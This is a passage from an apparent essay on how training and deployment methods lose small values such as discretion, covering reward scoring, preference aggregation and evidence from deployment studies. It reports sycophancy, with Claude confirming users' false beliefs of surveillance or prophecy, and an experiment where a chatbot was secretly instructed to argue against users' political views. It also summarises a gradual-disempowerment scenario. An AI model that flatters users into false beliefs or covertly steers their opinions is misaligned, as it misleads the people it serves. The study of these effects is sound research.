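Training data can still favor discretion after a developer drops pairs with close scores. Suppose an automatic judge scores answers on general quality and adds 0.05 for discretion, and the quality difference between two answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When only one answer in a pair is discreet, it wins 52.0 percent of the time. If the developer drops every pair whose scores differ by less than one point, the discreet answer wins 53.8 percent of the time. This leaves only about a third of the pairs, but they carry at least as much information about discretion as the full set. The preference for discretion disappears if the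 judge doesn't score discretion, or if every remaining pair contains an excellent answer and a terrible one, so that discretion never decides the winner.

The measurements are mixed too. Chen and colleagues added close pairs to DPO training for translation and summarisation, and the best systems were always trained without them. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing difficult pairs made models worse on tests of trustworthiness. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens in simple games and puzzles. Including exact ties made little difference there, helping in some environments and hurting in others.

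One repair is to change how the model learns from close pairs. Pang and colleagues used DPO for pairs with wide margins, then trained the model to imitate the preferred answer in 7,387 pairs less than half a point apart. They report better results than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks. But imitation training leaves out the losing answer, so the model learns to copy the discreet letter as a whole, without any indication that it won because it was discreet.

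Chen and colleagues instead allow for ties in the model of human choice. In one version, from 1967, a rater picks a winner only when the difference seems larger than a threshold. If equally good answers tie half the time, an answer that is better by 0.05 wins about 25.9 percent of comparisons, loses 24.1 percent and ties 50.0 percent. Wins still outnumber losses, so discarding the raters' ties would not hide the preference. With this model, Chen and colleagues could add ties without the drop in performance that ties caused in ordinary DPO. However, training on a tie pushes the two answers' scores together. If a developer labels every close pair a tie rather than asking raters, the model learns that discretion is worth nothing.

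### Votes that leave out strength of preference

Comparisons cause a different problem when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, while the high-income majority would slightly prefer to read about something else. If four out of five students each lose 1 unit of value from the information and the fifth gains 50, including it produces a net gain of 46 units. But four of the five prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

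"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when raters' preferences depend on something the reward model can't see, such as income, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat the others on average. A vote counts the same whether the voter cares slightly or desperately. Small preferences therefore count too much when many people share them, and large ones count too little when few people do, which is the opposite of the error made by a rule that ignores effects below a certain size. For example, letters that leave out personal details would rank high if most users mildly preferred them, but low if most users liked chatty letters and only a few, such as people hiding from a violent partner, needed their details kept private.

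Pooling preserves the ranking when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. In other cases, more data doesn't correct the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

The Borda result assumes that developers draw the pairs uniformly at random, but in practice the pairs often come from the model's own likely answers. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict accurately what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. They then trained it further on truthful comparisons of which outcome was closer to the real one. They drew most pairs from the model's own likely answers, and the best-fitting ranking departed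 from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. The further training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. A method that accounted for how the judge chose winners learned from the same comparisons without this shift, so the comparisons contained the necessary information and the Bradley-Terry objective caused the distortion.

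Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured a loss in chatbot data. In their dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes preferred the harmful answer in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 25.1 percent for one trained on all the votes.

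To fix this, they have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, reflecting how much raters might disagree about it. Developers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, which gives low scores to answers that some raters would strongly object to. This cut the 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The method protects people who would strongly object to an answer, but it also gives an extreme minority more influence.

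Developers can also collect evidence of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from how quickly a rater chooses, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. It compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of a single rater, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method matched standard training while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

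### Checklists with pass-or-fail criteria

For tasks with no single right answer, developers increasingly reward a model according to a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard formula, in which another model, the judge, scores each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that reveals one unnecessary detail but still passes the privacy criterion therefore loses no reward, while an answer that barely fails gets the same score on that criterion as one that reveals everything.

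Pass-or-fail scoring helps keep each criterion's influence in line with its weight. A judge can give finer scores based on how confident it is that an answer meets a criterion, but it is far more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the average scores of answers that met a criterion and those that didn't. With one judge, this gap averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Adding up the raw scores therefore gives some criteria much more influence than their weights suggest, whereas correct pass-or-fail verdicts produce the same gap for every criterion.

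Reducing a judge's scores to pass or fail creates many ties. When Fan and colleagues did this, the share of answer groups that a scoring method put entirely in the right order fell from 75.3 to 31.4 percent with the small judge Mistral-7B, and from 84.9 to 62.8 percent with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. This measure is strict, since one tie between unequal answers makes the whole group count as wrong. With the stronger judge, pass-or-fail scoring found the best answer almost as often as before, 95.0 percent of the time compared with 96.2. The correct order in this test also came from yes-or-no labels, so the test could not show what happens to an answer that partly meets a criterion. These figures are about ranking, and Fan and colleagues did not train a model on pass-or-fail rewards.

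Another problem is that easy criteria can make up for a critical one that an answer misses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the whole reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or meets two or more of them only partly. The next table applies three scoring methods to a rubric with two essential criteria, weighted 0.4 each, and discretion, weighted 0.2:

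| Scores on the two essentials and discretion | Partial credit | Pass or fail at 0.5 | Zero if essentials fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0.4, 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each method ranks the answers differently. The strictest one rewards only the indiscreet answer and gives nothing to the nearly perfect answer in the first row. Under the formula, discretion also has no effect on the reward of any answer that falls short on the essentials, so the more often a model falls short, the less likely it is to learn discretion.

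Other designs are less drastic. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives weighted partial credit for the criteria an answer meets and removes that credit only when the judge confirms that the answer made a specific listed mistake. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the criteria as a graph so that the reward can reflect the dependencies between them. Keeping the verdict on each criterion also helps. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can use these verdicts to work out which of two answers is better overall, but can't tell from that preference alone which criteria each answer met.

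### When rescaling shrinks or magnifies a value

After scoring the answers, many developers rescale the rewards. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program then calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Developers don't have to train a separate model to predict how well an answer should do, because each answer is compared with the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at a similar size whether rewards are measured in hundredths or hundreds.

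Suppose the model fills in a form eight times. A correct form earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and discretion adds 0.02. Four of the forms are correct, and two of the correct forms and two of the incorrect ones are discreet. The average reward is 0.51 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct, discreet form an advantage of about 1.02 and a correct but indiscreet one about 0.98. Being correct raises the advantage by about 2 and being discreet raises it by about 0.04, the same 50-to-1 ratio as in the original rewards.

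Now suppose all eight forms are correct and four are discreet. The rewards are 1.02 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Discretion has as much influence as correctness had before. The same happens if all eight forms are wrong.

Rescaling would let small values affect training once the model has mastered the task, but it would magnify any other small difference just as much. When a group contains only one difference, the size of that difference doesn't affect the result. If the judge favoured long answers by 0.0001 and the eight forms differed in nothing else, the longer forms would still get the full advantage.

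Some developers have stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them together. They found that GRPO often gives the same advantages to quite different combinations of rewards. With two answers, for instance, it makes no distinction between one that meets a single goal and one that meets two, if the other answer meets none. The table shows how much being correct or discreet would raise the advantage under each method:

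| Method | Correctness, half correct | Discretion, half correct | Discretion, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.00 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Separate rescaling, equal weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Separate rescaling, weight of 0.02 on discretion | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Rescaling each reward separately removes the rewards' original sizes, so a developer who wants discretion to count for a fiftieth has to apply that weight after rescaling, which GDPO allows. GDPO then rescales the totals across a large batch of questions, so a group of answers that differ only in discretion keeps its small advantages.

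Liu and colleagues tested the methods on models learning to use software tools. Correctness earned between −3 and 3 points, and using the right format earned 0 or 1. The smaller of two models, with 1.5 billion parameters, used the correct format 76.3 percent of the time after GRPO and 80.7 percent after GDPO. After GRPO without division by the standard deviation, it used the correct format 0 percent of the time, although its accuracy with the tools was close to GRPO's. The format reward had no lasting effect, even though this method keeps the intended proportions in the table. With the larger model, GDPO beat GRPO on format by only 0.6 percentage points. These experiments used rewards far larger than 0.02, so they don't show what would happen to a value as minor as discretion.

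A model can still learn to satisfy a value that has a low weight. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping answers short. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often one model's answers ran too long, because writing briefly was much easier to learn than solving the problems. To put correctness first, they gave the length reward only to correct answers. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of the model trained with GDPO then rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Designers who reward a minor value only when a more important one is met can expect the model to satisfy the minor value less often.

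### Clipping the largest rewards

Reward clipping keeps small differences and erases large ones, which is the opposite error to a size cutoff. If a developer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 1 for revealing an email address and a penalty of 100 for revealing a medical history both become a score of −1. One leaked medical history would then score better than two leaked email addresses. Developers clip rewards because one extreme score could otherwise outweigh everything else the model should learn from a group of answers.

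Fan and colleagues found that clipping can help when extreme scores come from the judge rather than from real differences in value. Their method finds the centres of the low and high clusters of scores in a group of answers, and moves any score beyond those centres back to the nearer one. They used it to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, and the model scored 52.2 out of 100 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 after training on unclipped scores and 43.3 before training. A very high score here meant that the judge was very confident an answer met a criterion, not that the answer was many times better, so clipping removed little useful information. By contrast, a leaked medical history is much worse than a leaked email address, so a developer who clips the penalty for it needs another way to prevent such leaks.

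### Limits that make some harm free

One alternative is to leave harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) train a reward model on people's judgments of which answers are more helpful, and a separate cost model on their judgments of which are more harmful. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost model's average score within a limit.

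They wanted to avoid pursuing harmlessness too far, since a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless. A fixed penalty for harm can easily be too strong or too weak, so their method adjusts it during training. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training maximises the average of

reward − λ × (cost − d)

where d is the limit and λ, which can't be negative, is the current price of harm. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

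Suppose the limit on average harm is 0.10 and the model's average is 0.04. The penalty per unit of harm falls, eventually to zero. Any change that makes answers slightly more helpful then counts as an improvement, even if it raises average harm by 0.05. If the change adds 0.001 units of helpfulness per answer, a million answers gain 1,000 units of helpfulness and add 50,000 units of harm. The penalty rises enough to stop further increases only once average harm reaches the limit.

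This follows from the arithmetic, as long as a little more harm makes answers at least a little more helpful. It is not a reason to prefer training with no limit. In human evaluations, three rounds of Safe RLHF made the Alpaca-7B model both more helpful and less harmful.

Limiting the average cost also allows some answers to be very harmful. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. Their cost model gives safe answers negative costs, so if the average must not exceed zero, nine answers at −1 can offset one at +9.

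*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews later methods that address parts of this problem. One replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another constrains the whole distribution of harm, which addresses rare, terrible answers more directly. Neither method by itself penalises harm that stays within the limit. A developer could do that by keeping the limit and also subtracting a small fixed penalty from the training objective for each unit of harm. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the change that added 0.05 of harm for 0.001 of helpfulness would lose 0.005 and gain 0.001, so training would no longer favour it.

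## Small effects repeated across millions of users

Developers train a model once and then run many copies of it, so a small preference that training discards is missing from every conversation. Human advisers vary more. When writing to a client's landlord, one solicitor mentions an illness because she forgot to ask whether the client wants it kept private, while another is so discreet that she leaves out an illness the landlord needed to know about. Across thousands of solicitors, many of these errors cancel out, but a chatbot that tends to mention the illness has the same tendency with every user.

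Suppose each of n advisers makes an error with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When a million advisers err independently, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and their average is off by about a thousandth of one adviser's typical error. If ρ is 0.01, the average is off by about a tenth of that typical error, and adding more advisers hardly reduces it. If the advisers are perfect copies, ρ is 1, and the average is as wrong as a single copy.

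Real copies are not quite that uniform, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and users tell them different things. Those differences average out, but the shared tendency remains. Human advisers are not independent either, since many of them learned from the same textbooks. One advantage of copies is that a developer who finds a shared error can correct it everywhere with one update. But an update can spread an error just as quickly, as when OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o to everyone in two days.

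### Rare distortions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful tendencies in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments in place of their own, or hand over decisions that depend on their personal values.

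The most common severe risk was false belief, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually came from Claude agreeing with users, not from inventing facts. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or victims of organised surveillance. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

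Sharma and colleagues apply this rate to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get about 76,000 severe cases daily. Over a year, that is about 28 million conversations (0.00076 × 100 million × 365). This assumes that the rate from one week of Claude use holds all year and for another chatbot's users, and that the ratings are correct.

The rate is so low that if the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the 28 million. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that check cannot rule out such rare mistakes. The screening step also lost about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a closer look, which lowers the estimate.

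The 28 million figure also counts risks, not known harms. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, appeared in 0.018 percent. On the same assumptions, those rates amount to about 18 million and 7 million conversations a year. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

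User feedback may not correct the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but not when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Moderate and severe risks also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were giving feedback.

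### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also deliberately give every copy of its chatbot the same bias. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built and 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. Some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

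The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer scale based on three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. Politics is also rare in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concern elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent ask whom or what to vote for. But the lack of chances was not the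 whole explanation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no further.

The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more. Reliably detecting a 1-point effect with the same question would take about 37,000 people instead of the 2,566 who answered the final survey. Yet Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. If 10 million voters used a chatbot that pushed them all the same way, a 1-point shift would mean 100,000 more supporters, although the confidence interval runs from 160,000 fewer to 370,000 more. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects would have partly cancelled out in a real vote.

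A company that tried this would also risk losing customers. People in the covert group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

### Rivers of time

Variety is especially easy to lose unnoticed because it is a property of a set of answers. If a chatbot gives every student in a class the same metaphor, such as time as a river, each student has a good metaphor, and only a teacher who reads the whole class's work will notice the repetition.

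Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. So answers from several models may be less independent than they seem.

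Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

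Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, most of them newer, and 80.5 percent included a river. Two metaphors chosen at random from that set would both include a river about 65 percent of the time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

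Studies of people who write with AI help are more relevant, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite two from 2024. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model trained to follow instructions made the resulting texts less varied. Doshi and Hauser reported that generative AI makes individuals more creative but reduces the variety of what they produce collectively. If so, each writer has a good reason to accept the help, much as each of Kahn's travellers had a good reason to drive.

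### Noise, fading and benefits

All of these results may be less worrying than they seem, because the effects could be noise, fade quickly or come with larger benefits. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though AI systems now out-argue expert humans within them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve. This is good evidence against large effects but little evidence against a 1-point shift, which would be hard to detect among everything else that moves public opinion.

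Larger experiments can test whether the 1-point shift is noise. As the standard error shrinks, the estimate should stay near 1 if the shift is real and move towards zero if it is noise.

To test whether an effect fades, researchers have to keep measuring after people stop using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues did this in a side experiment, paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was 0.101. If that decline is typical, about 84 percent of an effect remains after each week. A chatbot that had the same effect every week would then level off at about six times its weekly effect, whereas without fading it would reach 52 times that effect in a year. The estimates are imprecise enough that there may have been no fading at all. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political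 Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

Seven surveys during the main experiment showed no clear growth in the covert effect. This could be because the effect was noise, because it faded quickly, or because the chatbot hardly ever had an opportunity to argue for its position.

Benefits are harder to assess. In its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic describes Claude's influence on users' personal lives as "helpful, productive, and often empowering" in the vast majority of cases. That may well be true, but a benefit justifies a harm only if developers can't provide the benefit without the harm. Better help with relationships does not depend on telling some users that strangers are following them. A developer could test whether the benefits can be separated from the harm by randomly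 assigning users to the current model or to one that agrees less readily, then comparing both groups' beliefs, decisions and satisfaction several months later. If the second model kept the benefits and reduced the harm, the first model's benefits would not justify the harm it does.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that harmless-looking steps could eventually lead humanity to lose its influence over society. As AI systems improve, they outcompete people for roles in the economy and in culture. People have had influence over both partly because neither could run without them, so they lose influence as they become less needed. In this account, the loss could happen without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system, and it could end in an existential catastrophe.

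Strikes show how this might work. If people do 90 percent of a company's work, a strike shuts it down. Suppose software takes over another 1 percent of the work every month. No single month changes the workers' position much, but after 80 months they do only 10 percent of the work, and a strike merely inconveniences the company. As with Kahn's railway, exact monthly records would not reveal the problem, because they would not measure the workers' loss of power over later decisions.

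Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants may come first. If these teams outcompete people working alone, but the people in them increasingly send messages and make choices that don't reflect their own values, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside gradual disempowerment. Mass unemployment could bring protests, new laws or an economic crisis, any of which might halt the process long before people lost control. However, people would have to respond while they still had enough influence to succeed, and a gradual loss of influence gives them no obvious moment to act.

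Another objection is that delegating a task is different from losing influence. Someone who relies on satellite navigation has lost a skill but still chooses the destination. Voters and owners could likewise let AI systems do most of the work and keep the authority to overrule them. But whether they really have that authority depends on their ability to take a task back. A city that automates its benefits office has kept control if it could return the work to staff within a few months, but has lost some if nobody remembers how the office ran.

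The argument remains mostly theoretical. The studies of persuasion and false belief concern individual users, and small shifts in their opinions are not evidence that societies are losing control of their institutions. More direct evidence would come from records of which delegated tasks organisations have tried to take back and how often they succeeded.

### Choosing one answer for everyone who asks

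A model that gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends a message is in effect setting a policy. Anthropic advises Claude to think this way in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. Because Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and ask which response would be best overall. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm. Anthropic uses the document in training and writes that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but warns that the behaviour may not always match.

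Suppose a million people a year ask for a letter to their landlord, as in the earlier example, and mention an illness in passing. For 900,000 of them, mentioning the illness in the letter makes no difference. For 90,000, it wins some sympathy, a benefit of 1 unit each. The other 10,000 have a landlord who uses it against them, a harm of 20 units each.

The model could also leave the illness out and add a line saying so. Reading that line makes each person worse off by 0.01 units. Suppose 60,000 of the people who would benefit from including the illness then put it back, and 1,000 of the people who would be hurt do too.

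| Senders | Include the illness | Leave it out | Leave it out and say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 unaffected | 0 | 0 | −9,000 |
| 90,000 helped by mentioning it | +90,000 | 0 | +59,100 |
| 10,000 harmed by mentioning it | −200,000 | 0 | −20,100 |
| Total | −110,000 | 0 | +30,000 |

The third policy is best. A model that counted every effect on a single sender would also choose it, since dividing the totals by a million gives −0.11, 0 and +0.03. Adding up the effects across all million senders makes a difference when the model uses cutoffs. If it ignored any chance below 2 percent, it would leave out the hostile landlords but count the illness. If it ignored any difference smaller than 0.05, it would have no reason to add the extra line. Neither mistake is likely when the model uses the totals, which are 10,000 hostile landlords and a gain of 30,000 units.

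Thinking about policies matters for variety even if a model has no cutoffs, because the value of one answer depends on what everyone else receives. The river may be the best metaphor for any one student, but giving it to all of them is a poor policy. If ten metaphors are about equally good, a model that picks one at random gives two students the same metaphor only a tenth of the time. Instructions can partly reduce this repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling imagery or told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

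### What builds up outside the policy

Judging a policy one message at a time misses effects that build up in one person. Drafting an apology does little harm to someone who asks once a year, but someone who has asked every day for a year may be losing the habit of deciding what to say. Their requests can look identical. Sharma and colleagues warn that repeated instances compound, but their study examined conversations one at a time, so it could not track this buildup. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations could detect the pattern, but the user would lose some privacy.

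Small losses can also add up across different kinds of request. Suppose a developer reviews each of its chatbot's policies separately and ignores any that loses less than 1,000 units a year. If the model is slightly too agreeable on 500 subjects, such as letters, diets and business plans, and the policy for each loses 900 units a year, the developer ignores a total annual loss of 450,000 units. Applying the cutoff to whole policies instead of single answers therefore still fails the splitting test.

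The result also depends on which messages the model treats as the same. If it treats letters about damp, rent and noisy neighbours as separate cases, each policy covers fewer people, so its effects look smaller. But a single policy for all of them may overlook that a landlord needs to know about an illness when the flat is damp.

Finally, the model has to estimate who is writing. In the example, including the illness would be the better policy if fewer than 4,500 senders had a hostile landlord and nobody could add the illness later. A solicitor who misjudges landlords gives bad advice only to her own clients, but every copy of a model starts from the same estimate, so one error would affect all one million letters.

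## Keeping track of small effects at an affordable cost

Checking every effect of a million letters to landlords would take more effort than most of the letters are worth. Cutoffs exist to save that effort, which is also why Adler thought hurried officials might need them. A better method has to save most of it and still get the total effect roughly right.

### Which factors are worth ignoring

The economist Xavier Gabaix modelled how a sensible person with limited attention would choose what to ignore. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, imagines someone choosing an action, such as how much to spend, that ideally depends on thousands of factors, from their own wealth to recent discoveries of copper. Each factor gets a level of attention, m, between 0 and 1, and full attention to one factor costs κ. Suppose that a mistake costs half the square of the gap between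 the chosen action and the ideal one, and that the factors vary independently. The best level of attention is then

m = 1 − κ / (b × σ)², or 0 if this is negative

where σ is how much the factor typically varies and b is how far the ideal action moves when the factor changes by one unit. Their product, b × σ, is the typical difference that the factor should make to the action. If κ is 0.02, a factor that should move the action by 0.5 gets 92 percent attention, one that should move it by 0.2 gets 50 percent, and one that should move it by 0.1 gets none. The cutoff is √κ, or about 0.14.

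Ignoring a factor that typically changes the best action by 0.1 produces an average loss of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, a quarter of the penalty for full attention to it. Ignoring 100 such factors produces an average loss of 0.5 if they vary independently, compared with a penalty of 2 for full attention to all of them. But if the factors always move together, the action is typically off by 10, and the loss is ½ × 10² = 50. Even a correlation of 0.03 between every pair makes the loss about as large as the penalty for full attention. Gabaix's full formula includes these correlations, but the simple cutoff sets them to zero.

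The estimate used in place of an ignored factor also matters. In this model, a shopper who pays no attention to the price of bread assumes that it costs the usual amount. Most of the cutoffs described so far replace an ignored effect with zero, which is like assuming that bread is free. In the example of the 60 minor values, a rule that used the usual loss of 0.02 for each value, without measuring any of them, would have scored every proposal correctly at −0.2.

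The shopper also has a safeguard at the checkout, where the cashier adds up the prices so the shopper doesn't have to study each one. Someone with $100 to spend who has misjudged several prices may arrive with $101 of goods and have to put something back. Nobody adds up small effects on quiet or privacy unless someone sets up a way to do it.

### Running balances

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when training neural networks on many machines at once. At each step, every machine calculates a gradient, a long list of small adjustments to the network's parameters, and shares it with the others. Sending the whole list is slow, so some systems send only the largest adjustments, or only the direction of each one. If a system sends only the largest, an adjustment that is always small might never be sent.

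A technique called error feedback prevents this by keeping a balance for each parameter:

1. Add the new adjustment to the balance left over from earlier steps.
2. Compress the result, for example by sending it only if it passes a cutoff.
3. Subtract what was sent and carry the rest forward.

Suppose the cutoff is 1 and the adjustment is 0.3 at every step:

| Step | Balance after adding 0.3 | Sent | Carried forward |
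|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A plain cutoff would send nothing and would drop 30 units over 100 steps. With a running balance, the machine sends 1.2 units every fourth step, for a total of 30 units over 100 steps. The amount still waiting is always less than 1 unit, however long training lasts.

In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014) used the technique to train speech recognition networks. They cut each adjustment to a single bit and lost little or no accuracy, as long as they carried the error forward.

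*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of training that fails without error feedback. In one, two numbers, x₁ and x₂, start at 1 and should both reach 0. The goal is to minimise |x₁ − x₂| + ε|x₁ + x₂|, where ε is less than 1. The first term is stronger, so it determines the direction of every adjustment. A method that keeps only the directions always raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum stays at 2, so the weaker term never improves. Error feedback saves the ignored part of each adjustment until it is large enough to change a direction.

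They also proved that the balance stays bounded and that, in the long run, training with error feedback converges at the same rate as training without compression. Their bound on the squared size of the gradient after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T in both cases, and compression adds a term that shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018) had already proved a similar result in *Sparsified SGD with Memory* for strongly convex problems, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum.

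These theorems do not guarantee that any particular adjustment will be made soon, and Stich and colleagues point out that the method gives no control over the delay. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof assumes that the gradient changes gradually, which makes a late adjustment nearly as good as a prompt one.

A fixed cutoff can also work better than a fixed quota. In *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization*, Sahu, Dutta and colleagues (2021) compared sending every balance above a cutoff with sending a fixed number of the largest balances at each step. The two methods sent similar amounts of data in total, but in one image-recognition test the cutoff reached 93.9 percent accuracy and the quota 91.1 percent. The quota had let a large backlog build up early in training, when there was most to send. An official who reviews only the three most serious complaints each week,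 however many arrive, could build up a similar backlog.

Using a running balance to approve or reject decisions takes more care, because a machine can make a delayed adjustment later, but a road has already added its noise by the time anyone updates the balance. In the example of the 60 minor values, the balance on each value reaches a loss of 0.06 at the third proposal. If the rule counted all of that loss against the third proposal, the proposal would score 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 and be rejected, which is correct. But with 40 minor values, when each proposal is worth +0.2, the same rule would score the third one at 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 and wrongly reject it. The balance should instead trigger a review of all three proposals together, which would give 3 − 2.4 = +0.6.

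### Random checks

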